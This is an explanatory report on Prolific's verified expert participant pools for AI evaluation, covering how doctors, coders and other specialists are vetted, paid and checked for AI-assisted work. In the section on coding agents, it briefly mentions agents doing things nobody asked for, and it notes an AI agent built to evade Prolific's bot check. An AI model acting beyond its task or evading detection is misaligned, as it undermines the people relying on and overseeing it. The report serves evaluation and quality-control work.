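# Prolific's expert participant pools for AI evaluation

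## What the expert pools are and what AI developers use them for

Prolific is a London company that pays people to take part in online research. Universities use it to find respondents for surveys and experiments, and AI developers use it to find people to test, grade and correct their models. In April 2025 it began selling access to a group it calls Domain Experts, which includes doctors, programmers, translators, chemists and other specialists. Prolific says it has verified their qualifications, experience or skill in their field. Most of what outsiders know about this group comes from Prolific's own marketing pages.

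In spring 2014 Ekaterina Damer needed British participants for her doctoral research and could find no site that supplied good ones quickly and cheaply, as she recalled on the Prolific blog five years later. She told a friend, Phelim Bradley, who learned web development from a free online course and had a first version of Prolific running within two months. Prolific (2017) pitched the service as a better and affordable alternative to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bradley was taking a doctorate in genomic medicine and statistics at Oxford, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Prolific* (2023). Damer's own post and EnSpire Oxford's *Ekaterina Damer, co-founder and CEO of Prolific* confirm that she was at the University of Sheffield, though accounts of the company often describe both founders as Oxford PhD students. Its chief operating officer, Jemma White,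 did so in an interview with Asplund, *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*.

The pool had 120,000 people in July 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* (2023). White puts it at about 200,000 active participants and sorts the customers into four groups: academics, "frontier labs" (the companies that build the most capable AI models), smaller firms with their own AI products, and businesses doing market research. Sinha (2025) reports in *Prolific in 2025* that participants completed more than 380,000 studies and tasks in 2025 and spent over 8 million hours on them. Sacra, an outside source, estimates in *Prolific* that annualised revenue was $350 million in April 2026 and credits much of the growth to commercial AI customers.

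### Why a developer pays for an expert's opinion

AI developers have no formula for a good answer, so they rely on people's judgment. Usually, people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People also evaluate finished models to find faults before the public does.

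Any careful reader can do much of this work. Most people can tell which of two emails is more polite, for example. Medicine is harder. In *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*, Denison (2026) describes a model and a clinician who both find the broken bone in an X-ray. A layperson who knew the diagnosis would mark the model correct. The clinician can read the model's reasoning and notice that it misjudged the patient's age or weight, a mistake that did no harm in this case but might seriously harm the next patient.

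Raters can only mark down errors they notice. If a developer trains a model on scores from someone who misses a whole class of error, the training doesn't discourage those errors. This argument holds even though Denison writes for Prolific and the X-ray example is hypothetical.

### Three tiers of participant

Prolific's pool has roughly three tiers. Generalists form the base tier, and customers recruit them without any check of professional skill. Customers can still narrow the selection with about 300 filters, such as age, country and occupation, many of which rely on self-reported information.

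AI taskers rank above them. They need no profession but have shown that they can do common kinds of AI work. Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* explains how they qualify. Candidates for fact-checking must find and highlight the errors in a text and provide supporting references. Candidates for "comparative reasoning" pick the best of several AI responses and justify the choice against set criteria. Candidates for writing produce step-by-step instructions for a simple task, such as preparing a drink. Image, video and audio annotators take no test and qualify on their record of similar tasks on the platform. White counted over 5,000 qualified AI taskers; Sinha's later figure of more than 11,000 also includes the annotators.

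Domain Experts are the top tier. The first six categories below come from Prolific's customer help page *Domain Experts*. The seventh comes from *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, Prolific's overview of its current offer, which lists Google and Hugging Face as customers.

| Category | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Language | Specialists in linguistics, translation and localisation, typically fluent in several languages |
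| STEM | Specialists in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and related fields |
| Programming | Experienced programmers in languages such as Python, JavaScript, Java, C++ and R |
| General healthcare | Licensed professionals such as GPs and public health experts |
| Trust and safety | People with experience of content moderation, digital safety and online harm |
| Senior professionals | High-level specialists in law, medicine, finance or AI research |
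| Finance | Credentialed professionals for work on financial reasoning, compliance and risk |

Prolific says it is "actively growing" its finance network. In *Finance Professionals*, a 2026 job advertisement, it invites people with a finance background to take a 10-to-15-minute test.

The categories overlap. A senior hospital doctor could count as a healthcare expert or a senior professional, and a computer scientist could fit under STEM or programming. Some Domain Experts also don't have a profession in the ordinary sense. Prolific's help page for participants, *Domain Experts*, includes highly fluent speakers of a language and red teamers, who deliberately attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Prolific's checks therefore differ a good deal between categories.

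### How a study runs

To have programmers grade a model's code, a developer opens the list of screeners (Prolific's word for filters) on the study set-up page, chooses Domain Experts from the Premium tab and selects programming. Before the study goes live, Prolific shows how many of these experts are available. The developer can add more filters, or type a description of the people they want and let Prolific's software pick the filters.

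Frontier labs often do the same thing through Prolific's API, which lets their software send instructions to Prolific's. According to Prolific's *Finding the right participants*, the lab's software fetches the list of filters, finds the group for the experts the lab wants, creates a study with that group's filter attached, and publishes it. White describes labs that have built these API calls into their daily work, so they can request ten people one day and a thousand the next.

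The developer also sets the pay for each participant. Prolific suggests a rate and recommends paying experts more than generalists. Experts who match the filter see the study on their dashboards and follow it to the task, which may be in a Qualtrics survey, the developer's own evaluation tool, or AI Task Builder, Prolific's software for annotation and evaluation. The developer then reviews each submission and approves or rejects it, and the decision counts towards the participant's standing on the platform. Prolific quotes approval rates as evidence of quality, but they are a coarse measure because they record only whether customers accepted the work.

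Customers who do not want to do all this themselves can buy a managed service, in which Prolific assembles a panel and oversees the work.

### What the experts do

In much of the work, an expert compares two answers and picks the better one, or chooses the best of a larger batch, and often explains the choice. Clinicians similarly check a model's diagnostic reasoning against the evidence or rate its advice to patients for tone and safety. Sometimes the expert also rewrites a bad answer, which gives the developer a good example to train on as well as a judgment of the original.

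Red-teaming requires more creativity. Engineers try to make a code-writing model produce insecure code. In *Introducing Domain Experts*, Zauhy (2025) suggests that lawyers might give a model ambiguous clauses and security professionals might test it with rare phishing attacks.

A newer job for engineers is grading the work of coding agents. An agent works through a programming task by itself, reading files, running commands and testing the result, and it leaves a long log of what it did. Engineers read the whole log and grade it against a rubric. They may look for security holes or for places where the agent did something nobody had asked for, both of which are listed in Prolific's *Understand where coding agents fail in real engineering work*.

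On the same page, Prolific advertises trajectory data, a record of the steps an expert took to reach an answer. Prolific breaks a working session into steps, each with a state, an action and an outcome, and can add the expert's rationale for important decisions. For example, an engineer sees a failing test (the state), changes a function (the action), and reruns the test, which fails in a new way (the outcome). The engineer then notes that the fault must lie in the input data, not the function (the rationale). The finished code would show none of this. Developers can use these records to reward a model for good intermediate decisions as well as good final results (process reward modelling), or to train it to imitate the expert's steps (behavioural cloning). Graders can also compare an agent's run with the steps a strong engineer took.

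Prolific offers the same product for clinicians, but with less evidence to support it. Prolific's *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation* describes a medical professional's working session in wording copied from the coding page, including the failed test runs and the "final pull request". Doctors do not file pull requests, which are programmers' proposals to change shared code. Denison also says a developer could collect data on clinicians' behaviour at different stages of a task, but cites no study that did so.

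### The clinician programme

Denison gives the fullest account of experts at work on Prolific, describing an eight-month programme for an unnamed frontier lab. Prolific recruited 20 clinicians and verified each one individually. They reviewed patients' clinical images together with real health conversations between consumers and an AI assistant. For each case, they judged whether the query was relevant and the image good enough, then gave their own clinical interpretation. They proposed follow-up questions when they needed more information, and rewrote the assistant's response when they thought it had handled the conversation badly.

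The work ran over seven review waves, followed by a broader health study that combined several kinds of data. The panel stayed stable throughout, and the project tracked who had already taken part to avoid overusing anyone. Participants filled 492 study places, and the lab approved 465 submissions and rejected none.

Denison does not explain the other 27. They were not necessarily bad work, since a submission on Prolific can also end as "screened out", for example when a participant turns out not to fit the study. The figure of 492 is also a little puzzling, because seven waves of 20 clinicians make 140 places. Either the clinicians took several places in each wave, or the final study was large and perhaps drew on other people. A panel that Prolific assembled by hand for one customer is also weak evidence of what a developer gets by selecting a filter and publishing a study.

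Outside this programme, the available figures are mostly totals. Prolific counts 764 studies aimed at coders over 12 months, and Denison counts more than 1,200 aimed at healthcare professionals in the year to August 2026. Together these are about half a per cent of the 380,000 studies and tasks that Sinha reported for 2025, though the periods differ and a "task" may be much smaller than a study. The totals might well include studies unrelated to AI, such as a university survey of nurses' working hours, and neither shows how many customers used the Domain Expert filter. The coding total includes security-vulnerability evaluations for a national AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models. Prolific reports 100% approval for this work but does not name the institute or give the number of submissions.

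### How many experts there are

Early in 2025, before the launch, Prolific's *Train your models with verified domain expert participants, on demand* advertised more than 54,000 "experts" in STEM, law, medicine and other fields. In April, Zauhy put the size of the new pool at over 1,500. Two weeks later, Zauhy's *What's New* (2025) put it at more than 2,300. By August 2026, Denison counted over 20,000 in healthcare alone.

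These figures count different things, so the 97% drop from 54,000 to 1,500 and the later rise to 20,000 don't measure changes in a single pool. Prolific had checked the identities of the 54,000 but offered checks of their skills only on request. The 1,500 and the 2,300 were people across all fields who, by Prolific's account, had also passed checks on their expertise. The 20,000 are all health professionals, including nurses and others as well as doctors, and work in 42 countries, whereas the clinicians in the launch pool came from the British and American systems. All of these groups have been described as "verified", and Prolific now applies the word to its whole pool of 200,000 too. For a developer who needs radiologists this week, the number on the set-up page is more useful than any of the published totals.

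### The studies on display

Prolific now calls its specialists as a group the Expert Network. On the page where specialists can apply to join, it displays several well-known studies as research "powered by the Expert Network", but at least two of them appear to have used ordinary participants.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses severe risks from the company's model. Google used Prolific to test whether the model could manipulate people. It recruited 610 participants in the UK; some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the rest read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how much the two groups' opinions had changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. The report mentions no expert filter, and Google had no reason to use one, because it was testing whether the model could sway the public. *Evaluating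 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of this line of work and covers 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, whom the researchers recruited through crowd-working platforms. Google used experts for other parts of the Gemini report, such as red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons, but it does not connect them with Prolific.

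The other is PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did recruit through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They matched their British and American samples to census data and spread the rest across other regions of the world. They wanted to record how people from different backgrounds disagree about values, so a panel of specialists would not have served their purpose. They also collected the data in November and December 2023, about 16 months before Domain Experts went on sale.

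In the launch announcement, Zauhy gave two examples of customers who had found specialists, and said that both had used the general pool, not the new expert tier. Shovels, which makes AI software for the construction industry, found annotators who understood building permits. Each had completed at least 100 relevant tasks and had an approval rate of 98% or more. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University found professional illustrators. These examples suggest that the ordinary filters work fairly well for finding specialists.

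## How Prolific verifies experts and checks their work

Filters that rely on self-reported information work well for common traits but badly for rare ones, such as being a doctor.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 participants, 500 of whom are doctors. All 500 say they are doctors, but so do 0.5% of the other 99,500 (about 498 people), because they ticked the wrong box or wanted access to better-paid studies. A filter for doctors would then return about 998 people, and about half of them would not be doctors, even though more than 99% of participants answered correctly. If a check stopped 95% of the false claims and let every real doctor through, only about 25 false doctors would remain, and about 95% of the group would be real doctors.

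A common trait doesn't have this problem. If half of the participants were parents and 0.5% of the rest falsely said they were, only 250 of the 50,250 people who passed the filter would not be parents. But for very rare skills, even a good check may not be enough. If there were 20 neurosurgeons and as many false claims as in the doctor example, the check that worked well for doctors would leave 20 real neurosurgeons and 25 false ones.

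*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) found that most people on Mechanical Turk answered screening questions honestly, but impostors could still make up a large share of the responses when researchers were recruiting from a rare group.

### Tests of claimed programming skill

In *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022) describe searching for people who could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. They opened a short paid survey only to participants who had told Prolific they could program, then repeated some of Prolific's screening questions. A third of the 680 respondents contradicted their earlier answers. Among those who passed the basic checks, 206 said they programmed in Node.js, but only 55 of them (27%) answered every knowledge question correctly. Some of the other 151 may have been programmers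 who rushed, since the survey paid 35 pence and one question required them to run some code.

*Do you really code?* (Danilova, 2021) tested people on Clickworker, another marketplace for online tasks, and found that 42% of a batch who claimed programming skill did not meet the study's criteria. Both studies are older than the Domain Expert pool and tested people who had only described themselves as programmers. They show why a customer might pay for a verified pool, but they don't measure the quality of Prolific's.

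Short quizzes have since become a weaker test. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) pointed out that chatbots let non-programmers answer the usual questions. For *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026), a study of software security, researchers used Prolific's programming filters but also added three questions of their own. They showed the code as images because free chatbot accounts limited how many images a user could submit. This slows cheating, but a chatbot that accepts images can still read the code.

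### From invitation to skills test

Prolific invites existing participants to become Domain Experts by messaging those whose profiles suit a field it needs. It also advertises elsewhere for candidates who are new to the platform.

Denison reports that fewer than one in seven applicants to the healthcare pool reach the verification stage. This may reflect Prolific's ordinary waiting list rather than strict medical vetting. *Setting standards for authentic human data collection* (Haycraft Mee, 2025) reports that only 13% of people on the platform-wide waiting list, just under one in seven, get an invitation. Prolific decides whom to invite partly by which demographic groups it needs, so people who never hear back haven't necessarily failed anything. Denison doesn't report how many clinicians fail after they reach verification, which would be a more useful figure.

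Every participant, expert or not, must then pass an identity check. They photograph a passport, driving licence or similar document and record a short video of themselves turning their head. Onfido, which runs the check, gives Prolific the person's name, date of birth and the country of the document, according to Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ*. Prolific says it has more than 110 checks on identity, internet address and response quality. For example, it uses its onboarding survey to find people who rush, make little effort or use AI. Haycraft Mee says 55% of those invited get through.

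These checks help to show that a participant is a real, attentive person with only one account, but they don't show whether that person has a medical degree.

The next two stages are only for experts. Prolific checks their professional claims against independent sources, uses official registers "where they exist", and fails any claim without evidence. Candidates may also take a test in their field, and Prolific says it admits only the top scorers, though it doesn't state the pass mark. Denison adds that Prolific relies on credentials in some fields, skills tests in others, and both in others still. Prolific may permanently ban people who misrepresent their skills.

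### The route for each field

Prolific checks British doctors against the register of the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the UK. It checks American clinicians using the National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that identifies healthcare providers in billing and other records. In other countries it uses the national equivalent. Prolific says it does these lookups in real time. It also confirms each person's specialty, so that a customer who needs radiologists doesn't get GPs. The pool covers more than 35 specialties and sub-specialties. Clinicians who evaluate AI can also take a test of how well they judge a model's reasoning. At the launch in 2025, Zauhy wrote that healthcare professionals submitted licence documents and completed clinical assessments. In 2026 Denison mentioned register lookups instead, so the process may have changed.

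On paper, coders face the most demanding tests. Prolific finds them through referrals and on the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow. It looks for people whose current job uses the relevant programming language, and checks their background against GitHub or employer records. The skills test can include live coding interviews, custom challenges and take-home projects based on the customer's real task. Prolific calculates a single score from whether the code passes its test cases, how long the candidate took, how much each section counts, and a grade from an AI model.

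A live interview is hard to fake because the interviewer can ask candidates to explain their choices, but a coding model could do most of a take-home project. Prolific doesn't say how much the AI grade counts or whether every coder does an interview. When it builds a panel for a customer, it can match the test to the customer's task, but a developer who only selects the programming filter presumably gets people who passed an earlier, more general test.

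Language experts get one attempt at an unpaid test that takes 30 to 45 minutes. They need a camera, a microphone and a quiet room, and they may not open other tabs or get outside help, according to Prolific's *How do I unlock language studies?*. These rules make it fairly hard to have a more fluent friend take the test or to use a translation program. But the test measures fluency, and many fluent speakers would make poor translators.

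Prolific tests scientists on their field and reviews their degrees and publications. It also looks at their h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite their work. A scientist with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each. The h-index is good evidence that someone has done academic research, but it would undervalue a chemist who has spent twenty years in industry and published little. Prolific says it also considers work experience.

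Content moderators and red teamers generally have no official register, so Prolific has to rely on tests, work history and online profiles. Its evidence of their expertise is probably weaker than its evidence for a GMC-registered doctor.

### What a register lookup proves

Having an NPI does not "ensure a provider is licensed or credentialed", according to the *NPI Fact Sheet* (2024) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that issues the numbers.

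Medical students and unlicensed trainee doctors can get an NPI too. CMS's *Unique Identifiers FAQs* tells them to register under a special student code, so a careful lookup would identify those who did. But applicants choose their own codes, including specialty codes, and are responsible for keeping them up to date. A specialty in the NPI database is therefore partly self-reported, which is the problem Prolific's checks are supposed to solve. Prolific could instead check the licence with the state that issued it, and may already do so, but the NPI is the only American source it names.

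Prolific also needs to know that the person taking the study is the person on the register. CMS notes that NPIs can appear on prescriptions, so a patient could copy a doctor's number. Prolific could catch this by comparing the name on the register with the name it gets from Onfido. It may well do so, since this is an obvious step, but its descriptions of the clinician checks don't mention it.

Customers can't easily make the comparison themselves. They see a participant's Prolific ID, and Prolific normally forbids them to ask for names, email addresses or social media profiles, though they can apply for an exception. The rule protects participants' privacy, but it also means that a hospital's AI team usually can't look up its panel of doctors on the GMC register and has to trust Prolific.

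Customers can still test participants' skills. Reid and colleagues paid for a short screening survey and then invited the people who passed to the main study. They didn't need anyone's name to do this. Finding the 55 programmers cost them £193.

### "Experts" from the ordinary filters

Customers who want experts don't always use the Domain Expert pool. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of more than 469,000 scientific claims, each paired with a figure from a research paper. AI models have to decide whether the figure supports the claim. The researchers had a sample checked by what they call "92 verified domain experts".

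One study used Prolific's education filters to recruit a medical group and a general science group. Participants in the medical group had graduate degrees in medicine, nursing or health sciences, and those in the general science group had graduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. All lived in the United States, and they averaged about 2,524 approved submissions each. They earned an average of $14 an hour, well below what Prolific recommends for Domain Experts.

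They may have reported their degrees truthfully, but a degree is only a loose guide to whether someone can do a particular task. One example in the study is the question of whether two CT scans taken eight months apart show that a patient's disease is stable. A radiologist would be well placed to answer, but many people with a master's degree in nursing or public health would not.

Ansari and colleagues gave each of 200 claims to two people, who didn't see the official answer. The pairs agreed on 79.6% of the general science claims but only 65.4% of the medical ones. The researchers think this is because medical images are harder and more open to interpretation. That is plausible, but people who can't read a scan would also disagree a lot, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. In a later round, people saw the official answer and accepted it for 84.9% of the medical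 claims, though some may have deferred to it.

### Checks on submitted work

Real experts can still work carelessly or have a chatbot do the work. Prolific's pages for coders and clinicians list checks for copying and pasting, switching tabs, plagiarism and text that matches ChatGPT's. Customers can ban or allow AI, depending on the task.

The main tool is the "LLM authenticity check", which looks for signs that a participant got an answer from a large language model such as ChatGPT. It analyses more than 15 kinds of behaviour, not the wording of the answer. For example, someone who leaves the page for a minute and then pastes in three polished paragraphs would look suspicious. A separate bot check looks for AI agents that complete a whole study by themselves.

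*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports Prolific's own tests of its LLM check and bot check. When the LLM check flagged an answer, it was right 98.7% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. The bot check correctly identified all 125 human participants and every run by five AI agents, including one that Prolific built to avoid detection. However, the bot test was small, and new agents may behave differently.

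These tools suit expert work less well than they suit ordinary surveys. The LLM check covers only free-text answers, so it can't detect whether a doctor asked a chatbot which of two responses was better. *What are authenticity checks?* also advises against using the LLM check when participants need outside sources or tools, as an engineer reviewing a large codebase often would. Both checks work only on AI Task Builder and three survey platforms, so developers who send experts to their own evaluation software can't use them.

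Prolific also offers a refund of twice the cost, in credits, for submissions by AI agents, but *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* limits this to submissions that Prolific's own bot check flags. The refund doesn't cover agents that the check misses, or people who paste in answers from a chatbot.

Prolific also advertises human review of live studies, but Haycraft Mee wrote in 2025 that the company can't see the responses customers collect. Both could be true if the review covers only projects Prolific manages itself, though Prolific doesn't say so.

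### How often participants use AI

The best independent evidence on Prolific comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers asked participants to donate their ChatGPT histories and their records of work on the platform. They matched the times in the two records to see who had used ChatGPT during a study, then used an AI model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. The model agreed with a human reader on 88 of 100 sampled submissions.

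The data covered 712,930 submissions by 408 people between December 2022 and February 2026. They used ChatGPT for about 1% of the submissions. Most of the 408 used it at least once, but 21 people (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Prolific could therefore remove much of the problem by finding a small number of heavy users. About half of the assisted submissions included ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats, which the LLM check doesn't cover.

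The sample consisted of ordinary participants in the US, the UK and Canada who used ChatGPT at least once a week, not an expert pool. The true rate among them may be higher than 1%, because three-quarters also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, but participants who rarely use ChatGPT would probably have a lower rate. The 1% also probably includes some assistance that was allowed, since the researchers usually didn't know each study's rules.

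Participants were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid studies. This is worrying for expert work because expert studies tend to be both. Experts may behave differently, though, since they might need less help or have more to lose from a ban.

The low overall rate also makes the LLM check's flags less reliable than you might expect from Gordon's 98.7%, for the same reason that the doctor filter failed. If 100 of 10,000 free-text submissions involved AI, then even if the check caught all 100, it would also wrongly flag 0.6% of the 9,900 honest ones, or about 59. More than a third of the flagged submissions would be honest. Prolific sensibly tells customers to review a flagged response before they reject it.

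### What an approval rate shows

Customers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. In 60 cases, the study's ban on AI was visible in the participant's own conversation with ChatGPT, and all 60 participants got paid.

Prolific lets customers reject work for clear lack of effort, failed attention checks or a few similar reasons, but not for inaccurate answers. Customers may drop inaccurate answers from their analysis but still have to pay for them, according to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*. Prolific also limits how many submissions a customer can reject in each study, and customers have to reject them one at a time, according to *How do I reject or return a submission?*. If a customer does nothing, Prolific approves the work automatically after 21 days, according to its *Submissions guide*. Some customers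 choose automatic approval from the start.

Haycraft Mee reports that customers rejected only 0.5% of responses in 2025. That makes the clinician programme's record of 465 approvals and no rejections less impressive, since an ordinary batch of that size would have only about two rejections. The 100% approval that Prolific advertises for its work with a national AI safety institute is less impressive for the same reason.

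Haycraft Mee also writes that companies using specialist participants raised their approval rates on AI tasks by "up to 30%". A 30% increase is only possible if a company had been approving about 77% of submissions or fewer, which is far below the platform's average. The figure may be true of one company, but it can't be typical.

A high approval rate shows that participants finished the work and that customers rarely found grounds to refuse payment. A low one would be a warning sign. But a doctor who gave the wrong diagnosis in every case could still have a perfect approval rate. To check experts' accuracy, a customer has to include some cases with known answers or have a second expert judge the same cases independently.

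## What experts are paid and what the customer pays

Customers must offer every participant on Prolific at least $8 (£6) an hour, and Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends at least $12 (£9). At the launch in April 2025, Zauhy recommended starting rates of $30 an hour for language specialists, $50 for STEM and programming experts, and $100 for healthcare professionals and senior experts. Longer tasks should pay more.

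In late 2026, Prolific was telling participants that it advises customers to pay experts $30 to $100 an hour. The same two figures applied earlier, but $100 was then the starting rate for the most expensive experts rather than the top of the range. Some customers pay far less for people they call experts. The average in M2-Verify was $14 an hour.

### Rates in the job adverts

Prolific also gives hourly rates in its recruitment adverts, and the rates vary widely even within healthcare. Its job board has adverts for British clinicians (*AI Trainer*), *Doctors*, *Pharmacists*, *Registered Nurses* and *Mental Health Professionals*, and another job site has a copy of its advert for *Licenced Audiologists* (2026).

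| Profession | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors | $80 to $150 |
| Clinicians (UK) | $130 |
| Pharmacists | Up to $120 |
| Audiologists | Up to $75 |
| Registered nurses | Up to $65 |
| Mental health professionals | $8 to $65 |

Prolific says customers "tend to pay" these rates, so it doesn't guarantee them. The ranges for nurses, audiologists and mental health professionals top out below the $100 that Zauhy recommended for healthcare, and the mental health range starts at the minimum rate for any participant.

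Rates for the same profession also differ between adverts. Prolific offered audiologists $30 in an *AI Trainer* advert that seems to be older and appears only on other job sites. It offered nurses $80 to $150 in an advert that also seems to be older, so their pay may have changed in the opposite direction. Or the rates may differ only because the customers wanted different work.

Pay doesn't closely follow length of training, either. Prolific's *AI Trainer* advert for concierges, who arrange bookings and services for guests, offers $40 to $75, more than a nurse can expect. In the same advert, Prolific asks for "recent clinical experience", a phrase evidently left over from a healthcare advert. Because Prolific reuses text in this way, the adverts are only a rough guide to pay.

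Programmers' rates fall on both sides of the recommended $50. Prolific's *AI Trainer* advert for Java developers offers $40, while its *AI Engineer/ML Engineer* offers up to $80 and its *AI Training* offers machine-learning specialists up to $150. Prolific's *Help shape the future of AI*, aimed at programmers, lists both "£30 per hour" and "starting from $50 per hour", although £30 is only $40 at the exchange rate implied by Prolific's own minimums.

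Language rates are lower and more uniform. A copy of Prolific's *AI Trainer* advert offers advanced Arabic speakers $30, and the job site Inference Jobs lists the same rate for Japanese and Spanish speakers. On Prolific's own board, the *Fluent Arabic Speakers* advert offers $20 to $26 for judging how natural an AI model's speech sounds. Inference Jobs also lists general AI training specialists at up to $25, about twice the rate Prolific recommends for generalists.

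### Who sets the price

The customer decides what to pay, as long as it meets the minimum. Before creating a study, a lab that uses the API can send Prolific the filters it plans to use and get back a recommended hourly rate and a minimum. Prolific's *Reward Recommendations* strongly advises labs to do this.

Verified filters can have their own, higher minimum pay. By November 2026, Prolific's *Calculate reward recommendations* listed three possible minimums: Prolific's general one, one for the customer's workspace (its account area), and one for any verified filters in the study. Customers can't publish a study that pays less than the minimum that applies. Prolific's documentation doesn't give the minimums for verified filters, so it is unclear how much they protect experts.

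Developers could easily miss this minimum. The API accepts both GET and POST requests for a pay recommendation, but only POST accounts for the verified filters when it returns the minimum. A lab that used GET might budget for a rate at which Prolific won't let it publish a study.

Customers often have good reason to pay more than the minimum. Prolific tells them that good pay makes it easier to recruit unusual participants or people in well-paid jobs. A doctor who can earn much more from an extra shift has little reason to open a $20 study. Prolific also warns that very high rewards can bias a sample, because people on low incomes may feel forced to take part. That is a bigger problem for a survey of the public than for a panel of surgeons, but high pay also gives impostors more reason to apply.

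### The platform fee and the total cost

Companies pay Prolific a platform fee of 42.857% on top of the reward, while universities and non-profits pay 33.3%. A company that pays participants $70 therefore spends $100 in total, of which Prolific keeps 30%. The fee also applies to bonuses. Some customers owe VAT, but only on the fee. Prolific doesn't charge for participants who give up or run out of time.

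The pricing page lists no surcharge for Domain Experts, even though their filter is on the "Premium" tab. The extra cost seems to come entirely from the higher reward and the fee on it. A customer can estimate the total before tax with this formula:

**Total cost = raters per item × items × hours per item × hourly reward × (1 + fee)**

Suppose a company wants three people to rate each of 500 answers from a medical chatbot, and each rating takes six minutes. That is 3 × 500 × 0.1 = 150 hours of work. The table shows what this would cost at different hourly rates.

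| Raters | Hourly reward | Paid to participants | Platform fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | $12 | $1,800 | $771 | $2,571 |
| Language specialists | $30 | $4,500 | $1,929 | $6,429 |
| STEM or programming experts | $50 | $7,500 | $3,214 | $10,714 |
| Clinicians, recommended rate | $100 | $15,000 | $6,429 | $21,429 |
| Clinicians, advertised rate | $130 | $19,500 | $8,357 | $27,857 |

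Prolific earns over eight times as much from the clinicians at $100 as from the generalists, for the same number of hours. Verifying clinicians costs it money, but a percentage fee also gives it a reason to recommend high rates.

The time per item matters as much as the hourly rate. If three engineers each spent an hour reading each log of a coding agent's work, 500 logs would take 1,500 hours and cost the customer $107,143 with the engineers paid $50 an hour.

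The formula works only for customers who run their own studies. Prolific quotes individually for managed services, according to its *Get expert human feedback, fast*. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, which compares Prolific with a rival supplier of experts, reports that Prolific's revenue began to shift in 2024 towards large contracts with frontier labs. These contracts set a single price for participants' pay, quality checks and project management, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money reaches the experts.

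### Combining generalists and experts

A company can often save money by having generalists rate everything and paying experts only for the hard cases. In the chatbot example, if a fifth of the answers (100) then go to three clinicians each, the clinicians cost $4,286 and the whole project costs $6,857, about a third of the price of having clinicians rate every answer.

Generalists at $12 cost 12% as much as clinicians at $100, so this design is cheaper if fewer than 88% of the answers need clinicians. For language specialists at $30, the limit is 60%.

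Hard cases are difficult to identify. The company could send to experts every answer that the generalists disagree about, but three laypeople can easily miss the same medical error and agree with one another, in which case no clinician would see the answer. Sorting the answers by topic first would be safer, with every answer about drug doses, for example, going straight to a pharmacist.

The company should also have clinicians check a random sample of the answers that generalists handled alone. Checking 40 of the remaining 400 would add $1,714 to the cost. If the clinicians found no errors, the company could be about 95% confident that the error rate among the 400 was below roughly 7%, a limit that may still be too high for a medical product.

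The company could also have one clinician rate each answer instead of three. This would cost $7,143, slightly more than the mixed design without the sample. A clinician would see every answer, but nobody would catch that clinician's mistakes. The mixed design works best when generalists can do part of the job well, such as judging whether an answer is clear and polite.

### The work from the expert's side

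In its adverts, Prolific describes experts as self-employed and says that customers pay them through PayPal. In the UK, self-employed people have no right to the minimum wage, holiday pay or sick pay. Prolific also says that participants "simply volunteer for research projects and earn rewards". This description fits students who fill in occasional surveys better than it fits doctors who answered a job advert.

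Experts can turn down any study, but they have no guarantee of work. Denison's figures suggest that work may be scarce in healthcare, with more than 1,200 studies a year for over 20,000 health professionals. If the average study had 20 places, each person would get about 1.2 places a year. The studies may be larger, and experts can take ordinary studies too, but few could rely on Prolific for a regular income.

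Some experts also take an unpaid test before they start. Prolific can't tell language experts how many studies they will get after their fluency test. Someone who spends 45 minutes on the test and then gets two hours of work at $30 an hour earns $60 for 2.75 hours, or about $22 an hour. Candidates in several other fields take a shorter test of 10 to 15 minutes.

Experts' hourly pay also depends on how well the customer estimates the length of the task, because the reward for each submission is fixed. Suppose a clinician gets $10 for a task that should take six minutes, a rate of $100 an hour. If it takes 12 minutes, the real rate is $50. Prolific recommends that customers make up the difference, but requires them to do so only if average pay falls below $8 an hour, which in this example would mean the task took more than 75 minutes. The separate minimum for verified filters may not protect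 experts once the work has begun, because Prolific describes it only as a condition for publishing a study.

Prolific calculates average pay from the median completion time, so half the participants may take longer and earn less per hour than the average. Experts who check their answers carefully could easily be in that half. Prolific shows participants the planned and actual rates, so those who arrive after the first few submissions can avoid a study that is taking longer than planned. If pay falls below the minimum, the customer has 22 days to correct it, and Prolific suspends the accounts of customers who don't.

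In October 2025, a reviewer on SurveyPolice's *Prolific Reviews and Features* described two surveys that paid less than the minimum. She had messaged the researcher six times without a reply, and Prolific had told her to take it up with the researcher. Fairwork, an Oxford project that rates working conditions on online platforms, found in 2022 that Prolific had clear contracts and that people could refuse tasks without harming their standing. The review appears to concern ordinary surveys, and the Fairwork rating is older than the expert pool, so neither shows what experts earn per hour.

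## The move toward expert data and Prolific's place in it

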